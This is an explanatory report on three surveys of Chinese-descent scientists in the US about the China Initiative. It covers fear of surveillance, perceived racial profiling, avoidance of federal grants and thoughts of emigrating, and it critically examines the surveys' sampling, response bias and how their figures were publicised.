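# Surveys of Chinese and Chinese-American scientists in the United States on fear, racial profiling and plans to leave

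## Why were scientists of Chinese descent surveyed, and by whom?

In 2021 and 2022, three teams of researchers asked scientists of Chinese descent at US universities how federal investigations had affected their work and plans. The questions included whether they felt safe and whether they would still apply for federal grants, work with colleagues in China or stay in the country. "Scientists of Chinese descent" means researchers of Chinese ancestry working in the US, whatever their citizenship, so it includes both US-born professors and postdocs on temporary visas.

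All three surveys were a response to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran under that name from November 2018 to February 2022. Critics said it had a chilling effect, meaning that people gave up lawful activity, such as a joint paper or a grant application, because they feared investigation. The surveys tried to measure that fear. Readers need some context to interpret the figures, because two of the surveys had sponsors who were fighting the programme, and all three went out while its best-known case was before the courts or had just collapsed.

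### The Initiative and its academic cases

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 in a speech mostly about companies. In *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*, Sessions (2018) said that the Department of Justice had charged nobody with spying for China between 2013 and 2016, but had charged three people since the start of 2017. It was also prosecuting five more cases of trade-secret theft for the Chinese government's benefit. The speech focused on a new indictment over the alleged theft of secrets worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an Idaho maker of memory chips. Near the end, Sessions described universities as a newer target of espionage and propaganda. One of the ten goals in the department's fact sheet for the programme was a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", which the department described as researchers in laboratories,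 universities and the defence industry whom China was co-opting into passing on technology.

The university cases were mostly about undisclosed funding and appointments. Applicants for federal grants have to list both, and prosecutors can treat the omission of a Chinese post as a false statement or a fraud on the agency even if the applicant shared no secrets. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which reports one of the three surveys, describes failure to disclose as the most prominent charge. Drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review* and *Science*, it says the Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen.

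The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, defended the programme with a far larger number, citing more than 2,000 active cases and a new one involving China every 12 hours (Lynch, Raymond and Lee, 2022). The two totals are not comparable, because Wray was counting trade-theft cases and most of the academic cases did not involve theft. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering educators' magazine, found two convictions or guilty pleas of academics that involved trade secrets and none that involved alleged espionage. The best-known defendant to be convicted, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, had failed to report cash income from China and misled the FBI about it. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals, thought Lieber deserved the conviction but saw no evidence that any scientific secret had gone to China. Thorp acknowledged that real cases exist, and said the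 authorities were right to pursue the apparent theft of know-how from a Duke University laboratory.

The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did the most to frighten other scientists. Federal agents arrested Chen on 14 January 2021, and prosecutors alleged that he had left Chinese affiliations off an Energy Department grant application. They also alleged that he and his research group had received at least $29 million in foreign funding, $19 million of it from a Chinese university, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ drops China Initiative case against MIT professor*. More than 200 MIT colleagues signed a letter disputing the charges, and the university paid for his defence, according to the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* (2022). Chen's laboratory still closed, and his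 research group dispersed.

The prosecution failed on materiality, the question of whether the omission could have mattered to the agency's decision. Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties* reports that an Energy Department official told prosecutors the agency did not believe Chen had been obliged to disclose the posts at the time, and did not believe it would have withheld the grant had it known of them. Prosecutors dropped the case on 20 January 2022. To a colleague reading the news, the dismissal would have been only partly reassuring, because Chen had still lost a year and a laboratory. Chen's supporters founded the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF) in response to the case, and within a year the Forum was running a survey.

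### The inquiries by the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, ran its own inquiries in parallel with the criminal cases. The NIH inquiries began earlier and reached more scientists. In *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, Lauer (2021), who then ran the NIH's external grants, dated the agency's work on foreign interference to 2016. Lauer argued that undisclosed foreign jobs, foreign grants and awards from foreign talent-recruitment schemes had all led the agency to make ill-informed funding decisions.

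Scientists could lose their jobs without being charged with a crime, because the NIH wrote to their universities about its suspicions and the universities investigated. *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* (Mervis, 2020) reported that the agency had investigated 189 scientists at 87 institutions by June 2020. China was the source of the undisclosed support for 93% of them, and 54 had resigned or lost their posts. NextShark's *NIH acknowledges ‘difficult climate’ for Asian scientists created by China Initiative* later put the number of lost jobs at 112. The inquiries have continued, and *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) counts allegations against 721 scientists between 2017 and 12 June 2026, and 273 cases in which the agency contacted an institution.

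*Pandora's Box* (2024), a research-news column, reports that some universities have since complained that they felt pressed to act on shaky evidence because they feared for their NIH money. A biologist who told a survey team in 2021 that she feared investigation may have been thinking of a letter from the NIH more than of the Justice Department. In that case, closing the China Initiative would have done nothing to address her fear.

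### The end of the name, and what followed

Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's head of national security, dropped the name "China Initiative" on 23 February 2022 after a months-long review. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) denied that bias had driven the cases and said the department had "genuine national security concerns". But he said that grouping the cases under one label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He also acknowledged complaints that the grant-fraud prosecutions were chilling research. His division would now supervise academic cases. It would weigh the evidence of intent, the materiality of the omission and the link to national or economic security before choosing between criminal charges and a civil or administrative remedy. Scientists who voluntarily corrected old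 disclosures could expect that to count against prosecution.

These were real concessions on paper, and the Chen case had just failed on the test of materiality. Critics doubted that much would change. Thorp noted that the department was not winding down any of its 2,000 open cases, and Xie and colleagues wrote that the operations had continued after the name was dropped. Ambrose reported that opinion in Congress divided by party, though even Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, called the Initiative the "wrong solution to a real problem".

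The NIH did not say something similar until August 2024, when its director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that "certain government actions" had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers. The agency also published the decision matrix it uses to judge foreign interference, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *NIH Director Releases Statement in Support of Asian American Scholars* (2024). Bertagnolli maintained, however, that the NIH had applied its approach without discrimination. The agency would not call her statement an apology when Report on Research Compliance asked for its article *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024).

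Enforcement picked up again under the second Trump administration. A House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill that would have re-established a China office in the Justice Department (NextShark, *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*). Lawmakers removed the provision after a campaign in which the AASF played a leading part (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails*). Even without such an office, prosecutors charged three University of Michigan scholars in late 2025 (the law firm Steptoe, *House Select Committee on China and Federal Prosecutors*). That November, officers at a Chicago airport detained Youhuang Xiang, an Indiana University researcher, and accused him of smuggling *E. coli* samples. He pleaded guilty the following April, and the government deported him. Unlike Chen's case, Xiang's concerned a physical act,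 which he admitted.

In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told an AASF panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including searches of homes and stops at the border (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Most had not led to charges. Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which is harder to see from outside (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher is well placed to notice such a change, but he is hardly neutral, since he was Chen's defence lawyer. His evidence is his own caseload, which is hard to check because investigations that end without charges leave little public record.

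The Justice Department does not appear to have answered Fisher directly. The closest thing to a reply on profiling is an apparently official bulletin, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarised in *US academic and research institutions face mounting scrutiny over China ties*. The bulletin said its concern was with the Chinese government and the Communist Party, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans. Olsen had drawn the same distinction in 2022. In October 2026, after the arrest of an alleged Chinese agent, Bill Essayli, a senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, called Chinese espionage in the US "extremely pervasive" in an interview carried by ChinaTechNews (*DOJ prosecutor says Chinese espionage is 'extremely pervasive' in US*, 2026). His remarks support enforcement in general but do not settle whether investigators single out scientists by ancestry.

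### Who ran the surveys

Xie and colleagues set the three surveys side by side in the supplement to their paper.

| Survey | Dates | Run by | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona survey | May to July 2021 | University of Arizona and the Committee of 100 | 1,949, of which 1,060 from scientists with Chinese surnames | 6.8% |
| Michigan survey | July to August 2021 | A University of Michigan team | 295 | 32% |
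| AASF survey | December 2021 to March 2022 | Asian American Scholar Forum | 1,304 from Chinese-American faculty | Unknown |

The first two teams collected answers while Chen was awaiting trial. The AASF survey was open both when prosecutors dropped his case and when Olsen retired the Initiative's name, so some respondents may have answered before those events and some after.

The Committee of 100, a membership organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, ran the Arizona survey with the university researchers Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li. It campaigned against the Initiative, as did the AASF, which describes itself in *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) as "a leading national voice fighting for the rights" of Asian American and immigrant scholars. The AASF had closer ties to its survey's analysts than the Committee did. Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist,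 and Xihong Lin, a Harvard biostatistician, designed the questionnaire, helped to distribute it and led the analysis. They also chaired the AASF's data and research committee, and Lin sat on its board. The Michigan team had no such campaigning sponsor, but it recruited through Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities, whose members may follow these matters more closely than their colleagues do.

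The findings could be right even though the people behind the survey had an interest in them. Xie and Lin are eminent in their fields, and the paper was peer reviewed at PNAS and states that the survey probably exaggerates the Initiative's harm. The Asian American Scholar Forum's press release, *New Report Showcases Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2022), gave the percentages without this caveat and attributed a decline in scientists staying in the US to the "climate of fear".

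### Samples, response rates and intentions

To draw a random sample, a researcher starts with a list of the whole population and uses a chance procedure to select people from it. Because each person's probability of selection is known, a statistician can calculate how far the sample's figure is likely to be from the true one. A convenience sample consists of whoever the researcher can reach through available networks. Even a large one can be unrepresentative, and no formula gives its margin of error.

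Xie and colleagues class all three surveys as convenience samples, because there is no national list of Chinese-American scientists to sample from. The label fits the AASF survey better than the Arizona one. The AASF survey reached scientists through emails forwarded by the Forum's 55 members and 11 professional and alumni associations. The Arizona team wrote to every scientist with a Chinese name whom it could identify at 83 universities, and to an equal number of randomly chosen scientists without one. Who answered is therefore a bigger concern for the Arizona figures than who was invited.

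The Michigan team invited 927 people and heard from 295, a response rate of 32%. Arizona's response rate of 6.8% implies about 28,700 invitations, nearly 27,000 of which went unanswered. The AASF survey's response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people the forwarded emails reached.

A low response rate does not distort a survey's results if the people who respond resemble those who don't, but the distortion can be large if they differ. Suppose that 1,000 scientists receive a questionnaire and 300 of them fear investigation. If one in ten of the fearful reply but only one in twenty of the others, 30 of the 65 replies will report fear, or 46%, compared with a true share of 30%. Xie and colleagues expect this kind of bias in their own data. They also name social desirability bias, in which respondents know what a survey is for and give answers that suit its purpose. Some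 respondents may instead underreport fear, since a person who fears government surveillance has a reason not to describe that fear in an online form, even an anonymous one.

Another difficulty is that the questions about leaving the country record only a weak form of stated intention, because having thought about a move is less than planning it. Emigrating takes a job offer, a willing family and often a new laboratory. One respondent to the AASF survey, a US citizen, had already quit an academic post over what he saw as an "anti-Chinese atmosphere". He wrote that his family would have left the US for good if not for his citizenship and the pandemic's limits on travel. Conversely, a scientist who had no thought of moving in 2021 might leave after getting an offer from Beijing two years later.

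## What did the 2021 University of Arizona survey find?

The Arizona team surveyed scientists of all backgrounds so it could compare those of Chinese descent with their colleagues at the same universities. Half of the respondents of Chinese descent feared government surveillance, compared with about one in nine of the others. The survey is much weaker evidence of how common this fear was among the thousands of scientists who did not reply, and some of its most quoted figures come from small subgroups.

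### Whom the survey reached

Jenny Lee, a professor of higher education at Arizona, and Xiaojie Li, then a doctoral student there, had to build their own list of scientists. They used the web to gather the names of 75,762 graduate students, postdocs and faculty in science and engineering at 83 universities, according to *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021). They chose universities that ranked in the top 50 on at least one of three measures of research or citations. On the list, 14,247 people had Chinese surnames. Lee and Li emailed all of them, along with an equal number drawn at random from the other 61,515, and sent two reminders.

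The two groups responded at similar rates, 7.4% for those with Chinese surnames and 6.2% for the rest. Because a surname is only a rough guide to descent, Lee and Li regrouped the 1,949 respondents by the ethnicity they reported. There were 658 Chinese scientists and 782 others, of whom 136 were Asian but not Chinese. Lee and Li left the remaining 509, who gave no ethnicity, out of the comparisons.

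The 509 respondents who gave no ethnicity were disproportionately people with Chinese surnames. The published counts imply that 346 of the 1,060 respondents with Chinese surnames (33%) gave no ethnicity, compared with 163 of the other 889 (18%). Some may have quit before they reached the question, and some may have preferred not to identify themselves in a survey about the FBI.

The non-Chinese group is needed to judge how much of the trouble was particular to Chinese scientists. Other things besides the China Initiative made work with China difficult between 2018 and 2021. The pandemic closed borders to everyone, and grants are hard to win for scientists of any ancestry. The comparison is still rough, because at least two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were foreign citizens, who depend on visas, and Lee and Li compare raw percentages without adjusting for citizenship, career stage or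 field.

### Fear, profiling and views of China

The table gives the main results, with the number of people behind each percentage. The last column separately shows the other Asian scientists, who are also included in the non-Chinese group.

| Answer | Chinese | Non-Chinese | Other Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel racially profiled by the US government | 42.2% (272) | 8.6% (66) | 27.1% (36) |
| Feel considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 50.7% (328) | 11.7% (89) | 25.6% (34) |
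| Have had difficulty getting research funding because of race, nationality or origin | 38.4% (208) | 14.2% (83) | 26.3% (31) |
| Have had professional difficulties, such as over promotion, for the same reason | 37.5% (209) | 16.3% (98) | 37.1% (46) |
| Think the US should be tougher on China to prevent theft of intellectual property | 39.7% (259) | 74.8% (575) | 74.4% (99) |

Chinese scientists reported profiling mainly by the government. Only 12.2% felt profiled by their university and 10.9% by their colleagues, not far above the figures for non-Chinese scientists.

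The answers of other Asian scientists help to separate the effects of the China Initiative from a wider sense of discrimination. More than a quarter of them felt profiled by the government, compared with 4.7% of non-Asian scientists. They also reported professional difficulties as often as Chinese scientists did, which makes it hard to blame those difficulties on a programme aimed at China. The programme better explains fear of surveillance, which was twice as common among Chinese scientists as among other Asian scientists. All of these figures record what people perceived. A scientist who blames a rejected grant application on her ancestry may be right, but Lee and Li had no data on applications or success rates to check this.

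Among Chinese scientists, 55.9% of foreign citizens feared surveillance, compared with 40.0% of US citizens. This 16-point gap among some 650 people is too large to attribute to chance. However, Lee told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, for its article *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent*, that there was "no significant difference" between the two groups. That may be true of other questions.

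The two groups also disagreed about the threat from China. Among non-Chinese scientists, 43.5% considered espionage and intellectual theft by Chinese academics a serious problem, compared with 14.1% of Chinese scientists. But only 22.2% of non-Chinese scientists fully supported all FBI investigations. Many who wanted a tougher policy therefore had reservations about how the FBI was carrying it out. The other Asian scientists show that feeling profiled did not always go with a milder view of China. The 259 Chinese scientists who wanted the US to be tougher are some evidence that the survey did not attract only opponents of enforcement.

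### Working with China

About half of the Chinese respondents (335 people) and just over a third of the others (278) had done research involving China in the previous three years. Only these respondents answered the questions about cutting back. Among them, 40.6% of the Chinese scientists had limited communication with collaborators in China, compared with 12.8% of the others, and 23.8% had decided not to involve China in future projects, compared with 5.8% of the others. Other Asian scientists, only 36 of whom answered, had limited communication at about the same rate as non-Asian scientists.

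News coverage reported these figures imprecisely. Science's *Two surveys document harmful impact of China Initiative on researchers* (2021) reported that 24% of Chinese scientists in the US were ending collaborations and cancelling planned projects. The 24% refers to the 77 people who had decided not to involve China in future work, about 12% of all the Chinese respondents.

Lee and Li asked separately about collaborations that had ended or stopped early. Here the gap was smaller, at 19.5% against 11.9%. They counted a gap as statistically significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. For this gap the figure is about 1.4%, which misses their threshold but would pass the 5% test common in social science. The survey's evidence that Chinese scientists had become more cautious is therefore stronger than its evidence that they had broken off more projects.

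Chinese and non-Chinese scientists differed more sharply in their reasons for stopping. Of the 65 Chinese scientists who had ended or suspended a collaboration, 51 (the survey's often-quoted 78.5%) wanted to distance themselves from collaborators in China because of the Initiative. Of the 33 non-Chinese scientists who had done so, 9 gave the same reason. The 51 were only 8% of all the Chinese respondents. People could give more than one reason, and 38.8% of everyone who had stopped cited travel bans or visa problems.

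Li and Lee (2022) later combined the two groups in *US–China Geopolitical Tensions* and reported that 28% of scientists with recent China research had limited communication. This combined figure is misleading because the team deliberately over-invited Chinese scientists, who made up about a fifth of the original list but nearly half of the respondents who gave an ethnicity. Weighting the groups by their share of the list lowers the figure to about 20%. According to a notice in the article, Lee had disclosed an outside interest in the Committee of 100, which co-sponsored the survey, and her university was managing the resulting conflicts of interest.

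Scientists who cut back did not always give up their ties. In 2022, Lee described scientists keeping them through alternative funding, open-source data and multinational teams, according to Chik's *US scientists keep ties with Chinese peers despite crackdown*.

### The part universities played

Lee and Li also measured how strongly certain attitudes were correlated with limiting communication, using the coefficient r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The correlation was 0.36 for believing that one's own university had discouraged collaboration with China, 0.25 for feeling profiled by the government, and 0.22 for fear of surveillance. All three correlations are modest. Squaring them gives the share of variation each attitude accounts for, which is about 13% for perceived discouragement by the university and 6% for feeling profiled.

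The correlation suggests that many scientists encountered the policy through their own administration, but the government may still share the blame, since a university under federal pressure may pass that pressure on to its staff. One engineering professor, who was not Asian, had stopped accepting volunteer visitors from China because of increasingly intense warnings from university administrators "along the lines of" the FBI's. The instructions scientists got were often poor. About a quarter of Chinese scientists (24.7%) and a fifth of the others said their institution had given no clear guidelines on reporting conflicts of interest. An ecologist who had cut off all collaborators based in China wrote that "we do not even know if co-authorship constitutes illegal actions".

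### Grant applications and the written comments

The survey's evidence on federal grants comes from respondents' written comments, which filled more than 100 pages. A Chinese American astronomer had stopped applying to agencies that scrutinised collaborations with China. An associate professor of environmental science was "less willing" to pursue government-funded research because it might attract unjustified scrutiny. Lee and Li did not report what percentage of scientists had avoided federal grants.

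The sponsor's publicity made the finding look firmer than that. The Committee of 100's press release *New Research Reveals Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021) claimed that Chinese scientists had "purposely not pursued federal funding" for fear of scrutiny, "compared to scientists of non-Chinese descent". Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* (2021) went further, describing Chinese scientists as "significantly more likely" to avoid such funding. The 38.4% in the table refers to difficulty obtaining funding, not to choosing not to apply for it.

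Respondents' comments show what caution looked like in practice. An engineering postdoc was avoiding "hot research topics" and planned to cut short their training in the US. A biochemistry student said people at one university had cut every connection with China "just in case" after a professor was arrested. Some scientists who were not Chinese had also become cautious, including a geneticist who avoided even collaborations unrelated to their NIH grant. Other respondents wanted more enforcement, and one chemist thought the Initiative had "not gone nearly far enough". Lee and Li chose which comments to print, so the selection can't show how common any of these views was. For example, they wrote that numerous respondents had retired early but quoted only one, a professor who was not Asian.

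### Plans to stay in the United States

Among foreign citizens, 42.1% of the Chinese scientists (184 people) said that FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay in the United States, compared with 7.1% of the other scientists. US citizens were not asked this question, although Times Higher Education presented the 42% as a share of all Chinese scientists. "Affected" could cover anything from a passing doubt to accepting a job in China, so the figure does not show how many had decided to leave.

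Plans to stay were more closely related to fear of the government (r = 0.41) than to discouragement by a university (r = 0.24), the reverse of the pattern for collaboration. This makes sense because a scientist can satisfy a worried university by dropping a joint project, but one who expects FBI surveillance may see no remedy except leaving.

Lee told *Diverse: Issues In Higher Education* that thoughts of leaving were most common among graduate students and postdocs on temporary visas. She and Li later examined the graduate students' answers in more detail with their Arizona colleague Hilary Houlette in *Graduate Students and the U.S. China Initiative* (Houlette, Lee and Li, 2025). The article uses the same 2021 data, so it doesn't show later opinion. It covers 544 graduate students. The 268 who were Chinese made up about 41% of the survey's Chinese respondents.

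The results for students were similar to those for the full sample, with 48.7% of Chinese students fearing surveillance, compared with 13.8% of other students. Among Chinese students, 53.3% of those with foreign citizenship feared it, but only 16.7% of US citizens did, slightly more than among non-Chinese students. There were only 36 Chinese American students, so the 16.7% represents six people. If that figure is roughly right, most of the Chinese American citizens in the full sample who feared surveillance were further along in their careers.

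Among students with foreign citizenship, 39.1% of the Chinese students and 5.8% of the others (four out of 69) had considered leaving because of the Initiative or the FBI's investigations. The 2021 report appears to describe the same question, but its wording, "affected their plans to stay", is weaker than "considered leaving".

Houlette and colleagues then tested whether feeling profiled explained the link between being Chinese and thinking of leaving. They counted as profiled anyone who reported at least one of four problems: profiling by the government, fear of surveillance, difficulty with funding because of origin, or difficulty with career because of origin. The measure came from Lee and Li. Their *Neo-Racism, Neo-Nationalism, and the Costs for Scientific Competitiveness* (2023) interpreted the survey through "neo-racism", meaning discrimination based on culture or national origin as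 well as physical appearance. By this measure, 68.1% of Chinese students felt profiled, compared with 34.6% of other students. Students who felt profiled were more likely to consider leaving. Once the model included profiling, being Chinese had no statistically significant link of its own with thoughts of leaving.

Houlette and colleagues took this to mean that ethnicity alone did not lead students to think about leaving. The evidence for that is thin, because their estimate of the direct link was large but very imprecise and so did not rule out such a link. Students also reported both feelings at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. The team acknowledged that it could not establish causation or fully separate the effects of the Initiative from those of the pandemic.

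### Who answered and who did not

The 272 Chinese scientists known to have felt profiled amount to less than 2% of the 14,247 people with Chinese surnames whom Lee and Li invited. Those who replied may well have been unusually aggrieved. Ann Lin, who ran the Michigan survey, told Science that her higher response rate reflected keen interest in the topic. The Arizona survey's organisers also made their opinions public while it was under way, so anyone who looked it up before replying could have guessed what they expected to find. When the Committee of 100 (2021) announced the project on 23 June, its president said that "restrictions and fear mongering" had sent a chill through American science. Three weeks later, in the Committee of 100's *Q&A* (2021), Lee said that Chinese scientists were "unfairly being singled out".

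Lee argued at the survey's launch that fear had the opposite effect. According to Stanford University's *Stanford community members participate in event decrying the racial profiling of scientists* (2021), she said the Initiative had "likely limited the response rate" and made people less willing to report collaborations. About ten people had contacted her to ask whether the survey was genuine, which she said had never happened in 20 years of such work. Chinese colleagues told her they had taken part only because they knew her, and would otherwise have suspected an FBI trap. The high share of people with Chinese surnames who gave no ethnicity fits her account.

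Her evidence of self-censorship is weaker. It includes a comment from a respondent who wrote, "I have made some changes on all checked items", and explained that the Initiative could be used to entrap people. Lee and Li, like Science, took this to mean that the respondent had altered the survey answers. It could equally mean that the respondent had changed how they worked with China.

Both kinds of bias probably operated, and which was stronger can't be determined from the similar response rates of the two surname groups. If Chinese scientists who felt profiled were twice as likely to reply as those who did not, the true share who felt profiled was about 27%. If they were half as likely, it was about 59%. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese scientists is much harder to attribute to response bias. For the true Chinese figure to match the 8.6% found among the others, Chinese scientists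 who felt profiled would need to have been nearly eight times as likely to reply as those who did not, with no similar bias in the comparison group.

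## What did the Asian American Scholar Forum survey and "Caught in the crossfire" find?

Lee and Li's only evidence on whether scientists were avoiding federal grants came from written comments. AASF asked about this directly in its survey, which opened about five months after theirs closed. Among professors who had held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid applying for another, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the United States. AASF has since presented the findings to the White House, federal agencies and members of Congress. The survey covered only people whom AASF and its partners could reach by email, and it had no non-Chinese comparison group.

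### One survey, published twice

The Forum published the results in its own report in September 2022, and PNAS published them the following summer in a paper by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. Both publications draw on the same 1,304 people, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. According to *Data for "Caught in the crossfire"* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a note that accompanies the paper's data, the Forum administered the survey. In the Asian American Scholar Forum's *2022-23 Annual Impact Report* (2023), the group's leaders describe the paper's authors as "our very own AASF members" and list three of them, Xie, Lin and the MIT engineer Ju Li, among the Forum's founders.

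Readers of the news coverage could easily have missed the Forum's connection to the study. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* attributed the study to the three universities. It quoted two scientists who were "not involved in the study", although Gang Chen had joined the Forum's board and the Princeton computer scientist Kai Li was its vice-president.

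The forwarded emails brought in 1,394 responses. Xie and colleagues analysed 1,304 of them, all from scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts. In the Arizona survey, by contrast, about two-fifths of the Chinese respondents were graduate students.

### Safety and thoughts of leaving

The table combines figures from Xie and colleagues with some from *Reverse Brain Drain*, in which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summarizes the published paper.

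| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Had experienced insults outside work in the previous year | 83% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher, or are unsure | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the US | 61% |
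| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the US | 35% |

The 72% combines the 51% of respondents who did not feel safe with the 21% who were unsure. In its annual report, the Asian American Scholar Forum described all 72% as feeling unsafe. The 51% figure is still a majority, and it is the better one to quote because professors who were unsure did not report feeling unsafe.

More professors felt unsafe than unwelcome, perhaps because a professor can get on well with colleagues and still worry about the FBI. This fits the Arizona results, in which Chinese scientists reported profiling by the government far more often than by their universities or colleagues.

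The questionnaire offered five reasons for feeling unsafe, and respondents could choose more than one. The most common choices were government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers (67%) and anti-Asian hate and violence (65%). Fewer chose US officials' attacks on the Chinese government or its policies (38%), possible retaliation by either government against family, friends or collaborators (37%), or the risk that someone would report their words or actions to either government (31%).

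The first two percentages add up to 132%, so at least 32% must have chosen both. The survey took place during the pandemic, when assaults on Asian Americans were much in the news, and ending the investigations would not have protected anyone from those assaults. The 72% is therefore a poor measure of the harm done by the China Initiative alone. Pandemic travel restrictions may also have made it harder to recruit foreign students during the five years in question.

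In the survey, 61% of respondents said they had thought about leaving the United States. The Asian American Scholar Forum reported in its press release that they "feel pressure to leave". Some may have felt pressure, but others may have been considering a good offer from Beijing or the needs of elderly parents. Since 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to US leadership in science, at least half of the sample must have both wanted to contribute and thought about leaving. However, the 89% is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, because few professors who feared the government would have put the opposite answer in writing.

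Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much higher the 61% was than the figure for other professors. Thoughts of leaving can rise sharply among scientists of any background. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists in the US, not only those of Chinese descent, shortly after the federal government began cutting and freezing research funds in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in the country was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. A similar question in the AASF survey about how respondents had felt before 2018 would have relied on memory but given some idea of the change.

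### Avoiding federal grants

Among respondents who had already held a federal grant, 45% wanted to avoid federal grants. Among all respondents, the figure was 34%, or 445 people. Both figures are valid, but the first is arguably more useful, because a professor who has never needed federal money gives up little by avoiding it. However, the Asian American Scholar Forum wrongly gave the 45% as a share of all respondents, as does the summary at the top of SCCEI's brief. The body of the brief identifies the group correctly.

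Of the 445 respondents avoiding grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 65% feared that their collaborations with Chinese researchers or institutions would put them under suspicion. The fear of liability matches the cases described earlier, in which prosecutors treated omissions from grant applications as crimes.

The government could reduce this fear without giving up enforcement, by writing clearer forms and letting people correct honest errors. On 23 February 2022, when the survey had been open for more than two months, Olsen promised leniency for voluntary corrections. Many respondents had probably answered by then, so the 84% figure doesn't show what respondents thought of his policy.

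These answers are stated intentions, which respondents may not act on. A professor who relies on NIH grants to pay laboratory salaries may dread the next application and submit it anyway. Mathematicians and theorists need less money, so those with the same fear can more easily stop applying.

### Who was most likely to leave or avoid grants

Xie and colleagues used logistic regression to find out which professors were most likely to give each answer. The method estimates how each characteristic is related to a yes-or-no answer when the others are held constant. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of one-third is therefore odds of 1 to 2. The equation is:

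ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a professor is considering avoiding grants. Each x is 1 if the professor has a particular characteristic and 0 if not, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. Because the left side is a logarithm, raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the odds.

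The coefficient for fear of conducting research was 1.389, and e to the power of 1.389 is about 4, so professors who feared conducting research had about four times the odds of considering avoiding grants, compared with otherwise similar professors who did not. Their probability of considering it was less than four times as high. For example, if a third of the unafraid professors were considering it, their odds would be 1 to 2. The odds for the fearful professors would then be 2 to 1, meaning two-thirds were considering it, twice the share of the unafraid.

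The Asian American Scholar Forum's annual report also said that life scientists were 1.8 times "more fearful" than physical scientists, and engineers and computer scientists 2.1 times. These numbers are probably odds ratios rather than ratios of the shares who were fearful. If so, and if 30% of physical scientists were fearful, about 47% of engineers and computer scientists would be, a share roughly 1.6 times as high.

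Junior faculty and holders of federal grants were the most likely to consider leaving. Senior faculty, professors at public universities, and engineers and computer scientists were the most likely to avoid grants. Junior professors may be less willing to avoid grants because they often need federal money to get tenure, and more willing to leave because they have fewer ties to a place than senior professors. Fear of conducting research was more common among senior faculty, men, grant holders, life scientists, and engineers and computer scientists.

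Professors who had received an inquiry about their disclosures were not significantly more likely than others to consider leaving or to avoid grants. Fear may have spread mainly through news of other people's cases. It is also possible that too few respondents had received an inquiry for the regression to detect a difference, or that the professors hurt most by an inquiry were no longer in faculty posts and so were not in the sample. The result still weakens any claim that personal contact with investigators explains the survey's high figures.

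These relationships do not establish cause, because each professor answered only once. Fear may have led people to avoid grants, but someone who had already given up on grants, perhaps after several rejections, might also describe the decision as fear. A third factor, such as a friend's arrest or a general distrust of government, could explain both answers. Controlling for seniority and field does not rule out these possibilities. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a change in enforcement, or compare them with similar scientists whom the Initiative did not threaten.

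### How the sample differs from the population

Xie and colleagues warn that response bias and social desirability bias would both exaggerate the harm. For example, if professors who had thought about leaving were twice as likely to respond as those who had not, the true share who had thought about leaving would be about 44% instead of 61%. The actual difference in response rates is unknown because nobody knows who received the questionnaire.

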